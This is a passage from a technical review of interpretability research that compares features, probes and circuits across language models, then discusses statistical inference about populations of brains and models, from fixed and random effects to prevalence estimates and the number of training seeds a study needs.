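They fitted the maps on neutral text with no concept labels, so the maps couldn't simply learn the concepts. They also compared steering vectors at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so no vector could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

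Translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Translated steering vectors kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. The comparisons covered each pair of models in both directions for both concepts. Three gave a clear classification under thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, and nine were inconclusive.

The evidence suggests that detecting a concept transfers between models better than steering with it, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate. Probes are scored only on how well they rank examples, so a translated probe can lose a good deal of precision before its score drops. Even within a single model, the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, so researchers have to decide which kind of direction to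 translate.

### One dictionary for several models

Instead of translating between finished dictionaries, researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once. A crosscoder reads two models' activity on the same token, a_A and a_B, and computes a single list of features from both. In the version that *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, this is

f = ReLU(W_A a_A + W_B a_B + b)

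A separate decoder for each model then rebuilds that model's activity from f. The two models share one list of features, so their features don't need to be matched afterwards. But a feature can be active because of model A alone, so its presence in f isn't evidence that model B represents it.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced an autoencoder that avoids this problem by taking in one model's activity at a time and decoding it into every model's activity. The features therefore have to be computed from a single model's activity and still help reconstruct the others'.

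*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) is closer to hyperalignment. It converts each model's activity into a common space, then trains one SAE on a mixture of four models' converted activity, without labels for which model each example came from. The SAE activates 32 of its 32,768 features for each input. When two models were given the same text, they shared about 24 of those 32 features, so the number active in both divided by the number active in either was about 0.6. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, a model left out of the SAE's training.

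*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of a joint dictionary. It used four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. These models split text into different tokens, so the researchers cut the text into short stretches that end at the same place in all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder around a shared list of features. In half of the training steps, the four models jointly determine which 128 features are used, and in the other half one model determines them for all four. Each model's feature values must reconstruct its own activity and that of the other three.

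Using activity from one model at a time, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in activity on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs trained on each model. A crosscoder explained only 57.4%, because it normally relies on activity from all the models together. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on the same stretch of text, an average of 59 were common to all four models.

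The researchers could also add a model later by freezing the dictionary and training only a new encoder and decoder. They left out each of the four models in turn and then added it back, and each reached about 98% of its own SAE's performance. They also added Hunyuan-1.8B, from a laboratory with no model in the original group, and it slightly exceeded its own SAE's performance.

Some of this agreement comes from the training, which teaches the models to reconstruct one another's activity and teaches a new model to use the same features as the original models. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) directly rewards models for using the same shared features, though it also gives each model private ones. A useful control for all these methods would be to add a language model with random weights. An untrained model's activity still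 depends on the current token, so if the dictionary fit it almost as well as a trained model, the agreement would be little evidence of what models learn.

Features were more similar across models in when they were active than in what they did. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature's effect on a model's output, and these scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Steering with a shared feature sometimes moved all four models towards the same concept, but steering with features that detect individual tokens never worked. The researchers conclude that the models use shared features in only partly similar ways.

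Descriptions that were clear in at least one model carried over fairly well to the others. About 17% of the shared features had such a description, and these averaged 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across all four models. Limits of automatic labelling partly explain the low share, since even fewer features of the separate SAEs met the same standard.

### Matching features after training

Researchers can also compare how features are arranged in existing SAEs without changing them. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activity correlates most strongly with its own. They then compare the decoder directions of the paired features using RSA and SVCCA. RSA here uses features in place of the usual stimuli. SVCCA reduces each set of directions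 to its main components and measures how strongly linear combinations of the two sets correlate.

For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195. Random pairings scored 0.009 on SVCCA and almost zero on RSA. Unlike RSA, SVCCA allows stretching, so the gap between the scores suggests that a linear map relates the two arrangements better than a rotation does.

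The scores cover only a minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no strongly activating word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This usually left about 20% of pairs, and only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. High similarity among the remaining pairs is good evidence that some features have counterparts, but it is not evidence about the features that were removed. The method also requires both models to use the same tokens.

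Some groups of features matched better than others. In two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings within the group. In two Gemma models, features for countries scored 0.39, against 0.17 for random pairings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) used the same method on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B in *Semantic Convergence*. They found similar scores, which peaked in the middle layers at 0.73 for SVCCA and 0.22 for RSA. Results for combined groups of features were mixed. Nature and people together scored 0.63, but countries and people together scored 0.03, below the 0.13 for random pairings.

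Son and colleagues suggest that researchers could build interpretability tools on the smaller model and use them unchanged on the larger one. Tools that read or edit the residual stream can't be reused this way, because the stream has 2,304 numbers in one model and 3,584 in the other. These tools would need a map between the two streams, and neither study tested such a map by intervening in the second model. Language steering gave uneven results on the same pair of models, which is a reason for caution.

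### Comparing explanations without writing them down

An explanation of how a model does a task is harder to transfer than a feature, because it describes a procedure, and two very different networks can follow the same procedure. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) therefore try to determine whether two models share an explanation without first stating what it is. They define two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

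Nobody can check every such network, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They start from a model's circuit for the task and change components outside it. The altered model should still do the task in the same way, so it counts as another implementation of the same explanation.

Their test compares two variants of model 1 with each other and with a variant of model 2, using how well a linear map converts one network's activity into another's. If the two variants of model 1 are the closer pair, the test scores a point. It then repeats this with the models' roles reversed. After n rounds with a total of s points,

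congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models share an explanation, variants of the same model should be the closer pair only about half the time, so s is about equal to n and congruity is close to 1. If variants of the same model are the closer pair 90% of the time, s/n is 1.8 and congruity is 0.2. The variants show how much two networks can differ while using the same procedure, a baseline that an RSA or CKA score alone lacks.

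Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose procedures they already knew. They hand-coded six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the procedures sort the list and two count its entries. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Networks with different sorting procedures had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting networks, so the score also reflects how closely two procedures are related.

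Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of various sizes share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs, each made up of a Pythia model and a GPT-2 model, had unexpectedly high congruity, which they could not explain.

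The grouping matches the known circuits, but it also matches model family. GPT-2 and Pythia models differ in their training data and design, which could make their activity less alike even if they used the same procedure. The results from the hand-coded networks partly address this concern, since networks with the same procedure matched despite having different architectures. A stronger test would use two language models from different families that are known to share a procedure, or two from the same family that are known not to.

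Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far apart two explanations can be, given how similar the models' activity is. The upper limit grows with the variety of networks that fit each explanation. So if an explanation is vague and many networks fit it, similar activity guarantees very little about how close the two explanations are.

They conclude that, for this task, a researcher could study Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B. To confirm this, the researcher would use the explanation of the small model to predict the effects of ablating particular components of the large one, then test those predictions on new sentences. For now, the method saves less work than this suggests, because generating the variants requires knowing the circuit in both models.

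## How many brains or models must be studied before a claim covers the rest?

A researcher might train one language model from ten random seeds, ablate the same kind of attention head in each copy, and see performance drop. The researcher could conclude that the head matters in these ten copies, on average across all the copies anyone could train, or in most of them. These claims need different evidence, because the average effect can be well above zero even when most copies show no effect. For example, zeroing grammar units lowered average accuracy across the models Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested, but had almost no effect in DeepSeek.

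### Fixed and random effects

In a brain study, person k's measured effect is

d_k = μ + b_k + e_k

where μ is the population average, b_k is how far this person's true effect lies from it, and e_k is measurement error. Call the variances of the last two σ_b² and σ_e². A fixed-effects analysis treats measurement error as the only source of uncertainty, while a random-effects analysis also allows for the luck of which people the researcher happened to scan. With n people, the standard errors of the average are

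fixed: √(σ_e² / n)

random: √((σ_b² + σ_e²) / n)

A fixed-effects analysis has a smaller error term, so more of its results reach significance. However, its conclusions apply only to the people in the study, according to Friston, Holmes and colleagues (1999) in *Multisubject fMRI Studies and Conjunction Analyses*.

More data per person doesn't remove this limit. Suppose 50 people complete 20 trials each, with a between-person standard deviation (σ_b) of 2 and a trial-to-trial standard deviation of 10. The standard error is then 0.32 in a fixed-effects analysis and 0.42 in a random-effects analysis. With 500 trials each, the fixed-effects error falls to 0.06, but the random-effects error is still 0.29. Only adding people can bring it below 0.28.

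An interpretability researcher who tests one model on 10,000 prompts and computes an error bar across prompts has done a fixed-effects analysis. The error bar measures uncertainty about the result for that model only. Likewise, 10,000 neurons from one model are a sample of one if the claim is about models in general.

### When a significant average means only "some"

A random-effects test normally supports a claim about the population average, but it fails for a common measurement, the accuracy of a classifier trained on each person's brain activity. Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2015), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, consider studies that test whether the average accuracy is above chance. A person's estimated accuracy can fall below chance because of sampling error, but their true accuracy can't, because a brain region can't carry less than zero information.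 The average true accuracy can therefore equal chance only if everyone's true accuracy does. Rejecting that possibility shows only that some people have the information, which a fixed-effects analysis would also show.

If one person in five has a true accuracy of 70% and the rest are at chance (50%), the average is 54%. A large enough study will find this average significantly above chance, although the effect is absent in four people out of five.

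If a probe for some concept scores above chance on average across 20 AI models, at least one of those models probably encodes the concept. To claim that models typically encode it, a researcher has to count the models in which the probe scores above chance.

### Counting cases

Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, recommend testing each person separately and estimating what share of the population would pass. If the test has a false positive rate α and the true share is γ, the chance that a randomly chosen person passes is

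θ = γ + (1 − γ)α

If k of n people pass, the best estimate of γ is

(k/n − α) / (1 − α)

With 24 passes out of 30 and α = 0.05, this gives an estimate of 0.79 for γ. Ince and colleagues' method gives a 96% probability that γ is between 0.61 and 0.91.

Prevalence and the average can lead to different conclusions. In one simulation, individual effects varied around an average of exactly zero. The test of the average correctly found no effect, yet 32 of 50 simulated people had a significant effect, some positive and some negative, for an estimated prevalence of 62%. In another simulation, two groups had the same average effect, but everyone in one group had a moderate effect, while a quarter of the other group had a very large effect and the rest had almost none.

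Counting the cases that show an effect also works when the effect is in a different place in each case. Ince and colleagues simulated 20 people whose brains all responded to a stimulus, but at different times between 100 and 400 milliseconds after it. The average across people was not significant at any time point. Testing each person over the whole window, with a correction for the number of time points, gave an estimated prevalence of 100%. Similarly, a researcher could search all of a model's layers for a previous-token head, correct for the size of the search, and record only whether the model has one.

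The prevalence estimate counts only effects that the test can detect, so it depends on how much data each case has. In a simulation with 20 noisy trials per person, 11 of 50 people passed the test, which implies a prevalence of about 18%, although practically everyone in the simulated population had some effect. A low estimate may therefore mean that the test was weak. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* notes that the method applies directly to deep neural networks, where weak tests are easier to avoid because running more inputs takes little effort.

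### Ten out of ten

The simplest case is a finding that appears in every case examined. If its prevalence is γ, the chance that n independently drawn cases all show it is γⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives a one-sided 95% lower limit on the prevalence:

γ_min = 0.05^(1/n)

Friston and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 1999 to infer, from an effect seen in everyone they scanned, that at least a certain share of people would show it. The formula leaves out false positives. With a 5% false positive rate, the limit is a little lower, as the last column shows.

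| Cases, all showing the finding | Lower limit on prevalence | With 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 37% | 34% |
| 5 | 55% | 53% |
| 10 | 74% | 73% |
| 20 | 86% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 95% |

If all five brains or models studied have a property, that is enough to claim that most do. Claiming that nearly all do requires many more, and a single exception makes a large difference. The lower confidence limit on the proportion with the property is 74% when ten out of ten have it, but 61% when nine out of ten do. One well-tested failure refutes the claim that every case has the property, which no number of successes can establish.

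### The dispute over thousands of people

These numbers concern whether an effect is present. Neuroscientists need far larger samples to find out whether differences between brains go with differences in behaviour. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. In the main analysis of 3,928 children, the typical correlation between a brain measure and a score for cognition or mental health was 0.01. The strongest 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16.

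The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. In samples of that size, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions. Small studies also tend to find significance only when chance has inflated the effect, and journals prefer to publish significant results. About 5% of associations replicated in samples of fewer than 500 people, compared with 25% in samples of nearly 2,000. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% power takes about 2,200 people, or 9,500 after correcting for the number of associations tested.

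Some critics replied that the right analysis or design needs fewer people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argue for models that combine many brain measures into one prediction. Marek and colleagues had also found stronger correlations with such models, reaching 0.39 for one type of intelligence score. But the average correlation fell from 0.46 in the data used to build the models to 0.17 in new data. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, point to study design as another way to improve replication.

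Better measurement of each person should help too, and the formula for how noise weakens a correlation gives a rough estimate of how much. Marek and colleagues put the reliability of connectivity in the children's scans at 0.48. If perfect scans raised a correlation of 0.06 to 0.06/√0.48, or 0.087, the number of people needed would fall from about 2,200 to about 1,000, which is still far more than 25. Hermosillo and colleagues got a somewhat smaller reduction by using regions where children's networks agree. A more recent paper, *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, still cites the need for thousands of people.

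In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) asked how to divide a budget between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer. Across nine datasets and 76 traits, they predicted each person's score from their brain scan. For scans of up to 20 minutes, accuracy depended mostly on the total scanning time across all participants, so doubling each person's scan time made up for halving the number of people. Beyond 20 minutes, adding people improved accuracy more than lengthening the scans. With 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each, accuracy was 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45, while lengthening the scans to 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40, despite requiring more scanning in total.

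Their theory explains why. With N people and T minutes each, the uncertainty in a prediction behaves roughly like

a/N + b/(N × T)

Longer scans shrink only the second term, just as extra trials shrink only the measurement error in a random-effects analysis. But each person also costs money to recruit. If that cost is c and each minute costs m, the scan length that gives the least uncertainty for a fixed budget is

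T = √(bc / am)

so expensive participants justify long scans. With realistic costs, 30 minutes was the best choice on average and 22% cheaper than 10 minutes for the same accuracy.

Marek and colleagues say that not all brain imaging needs thousands of participants. Averaging scans from 25 people is enough to map the typical organisation of the brain, and repeated scans of one person are enough to map that person's brain.

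### A few people in depth

In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend studies that make thousands of measurements on a few people. They treat each person as a complete replication of the experiment, so if three people all show the same pattern, the original result has been replicated twice. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out how memories fade by testing only himself, and papers on vision still often report two or three observers. Smith and Little see no sign of a replication crisis in vision research. They admit that the famous successes are a biased sample of old single-person studies, because less successful ones tend to be forgotten.

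Smith and Little also question the value of large samples when nobody has said which population they represent. A precise average for "people" means little if the participants were whoever was available. But small samples work in vision research, their example, partly because the measurements are precise and practised observers differ little. Researchers can't assume the same of the prefrontal cortex, for example, where Ladwig and colleagues found that some language patches existed in only four people out of ten. Smith and Little accept that questions about how people differ need larger samples.

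Naselaris, Allen and Kay, in *Extensive sampling for complete models of individual brains*, argue for showing each participant many stimuli. Features of natural images are correlated, so a neuron that responds to yellow can appear to respond to bananas if the researcher shows too few pictures. Separating the two requires more pictures, because showing the same few to more people would repeat the mistake. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, the group showed eight people about 73,000 scenes in total over nearly a year, which would have taken eight years with one participant.

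Naselaris and colleagues propose building a detailed model of one brain, then testing it on a second or third person, which needs much less data than building a new model. By the formula above, success in all three people would guarantee only that the prevalence is at least 37%. Naselaris and colleagues rely on earlier evidence, which the formula leaves out, that the layout of the visual system is similar in most people and even across species. Relying on such evidence is reasonable for basic visual organisation, but much less so for a function that nobody has compared between people. They acknowledge that their approach can't establish how the size or layout of regions varies across the population.

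### What is a population of models?

The formula for prevalence applies only to a population from which the researcher could, in principle, draw cases at random. For AI models, that means stating which architectures, starting weights and training data are eligible, and how likely each is to be drawn. Researchers who write "language models do X" have usually studied one of three different populations.

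Models of one design trained from different random seeds come closest to the textbook case of independent random sampling. A random number generator draws each model's starting weights, and one run doesn't influence the next. But the population is narrow because everything else about the design is fixed.

The sizes in a model family are not a random sample, because a developer chooses them. A researcher can look for a trend across them but has to justify extending it to other sizes. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell at every size except the largest. A researcher who saw this drop in all 40 runs at the four smaller sizes would calculate a prevalence of at least 93%, but that estimate would not hold for the models with 410 million parameters.

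Most readers have in mind models from different developers, which are the hardest population to sample. Trott points out that existing models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, but a researcher could list every model available today and draw from the list at random. The result would cover the listed models but not those released later.

These models are also not independent. Many learn from much the same web text, nearly all are transformers, and some learn from the outputs of another model, their "teacher". If a finding depends on something they share, checking more of them adds little. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If n cases come in groups of m, and cases in the same group are correlated at ρ, they carry about as much information as

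n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Suppose a finding holds in 12 models, four from each of three developers. Treated as independent, they give a lower limit of 78%. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth 4.8 cases and the limit is about 54%. If models from one developer always agree, they are worth three cases, and the limit is 37%. Ten models fine-tuned from one parent may be worth little more than one.

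Nobody knows ρ in advance, and it will differ from one finding to another. This correction also assumes that the three developers are independent, but shared data and teacher models make that doubtful. A researcher choosing a fourth model to test will usually learn more from one with a different developer, dataset and design than from another member of the same family.

### What ten seeds license

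If ten training runs of a model, each with a different random seed, all pass a well-controlled test, the researcher can be 95% confident that at least 74% of further runs with the same design, data and training procedure would pass it too. The result doesn't extend to models of another size, from another developer or trained on another dataset. It also doesn't show that the ten models work the same way.

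The calculation also requires that the researcher didn't use the same ten seeds to choose the finding or tune the test. To meet this requirement, the researcher can explore one seed freely, fix the test, and then run it on the other nine. If all nine pass, the limit is 72%, only slightly lower than with all ten. Because training a model takes much more compute than running it, the reasoning behind Ooi and colleagues' formula also suggests testing each seed on many inputs.

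Few researchers could afford to train ten language models for one study, so released sets are useful. PolyPythias added nine runs to the original one at each of five sizes, making 50 runs with 154 saved checkpoints each. Within a size, the runs differ only in their seed. Earlier sets are more limited. MultiBERTs has 25 runs of a single size, another set has ten runs of GPT-2 split between two sizes, and a third has ten 7-billion-parameter models but no released checkpoints.

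Pythia models trained from different random seeds had nearly the same accuracy at most sizes, but they often answered individual multiple-choice questions differently. Their agreement with the original run on these questions settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean choosing the same answer 62.5% of the time. A finding about accuracy can therefore hold for nearly all seeds even when a finding about how the model handles a particular question does not.

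Two runs, both at 410 million parameters, had accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. They were also the only runs whose training error suddenly spiked. If 20% of runs at this size go wrong in this way, a study of three seeds has a 51% chance of missing the problem, and a study of ten has an 11% chance. A researcher who uses only one seed might unknowingly be studying a failed run.

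Van der Wal and colleagues also found that the models' representations of language develop similarly at all five sizes, which gives some support for using small models to predict larger ones. But the largest model in the set has only 410 million parameters, because the researchers used their computing resources for seeds and checkpoints instead of size. Trott notes that most larger models are available with only one seed, so researchers can't measure how much of what they find in one would recur in a second training run.
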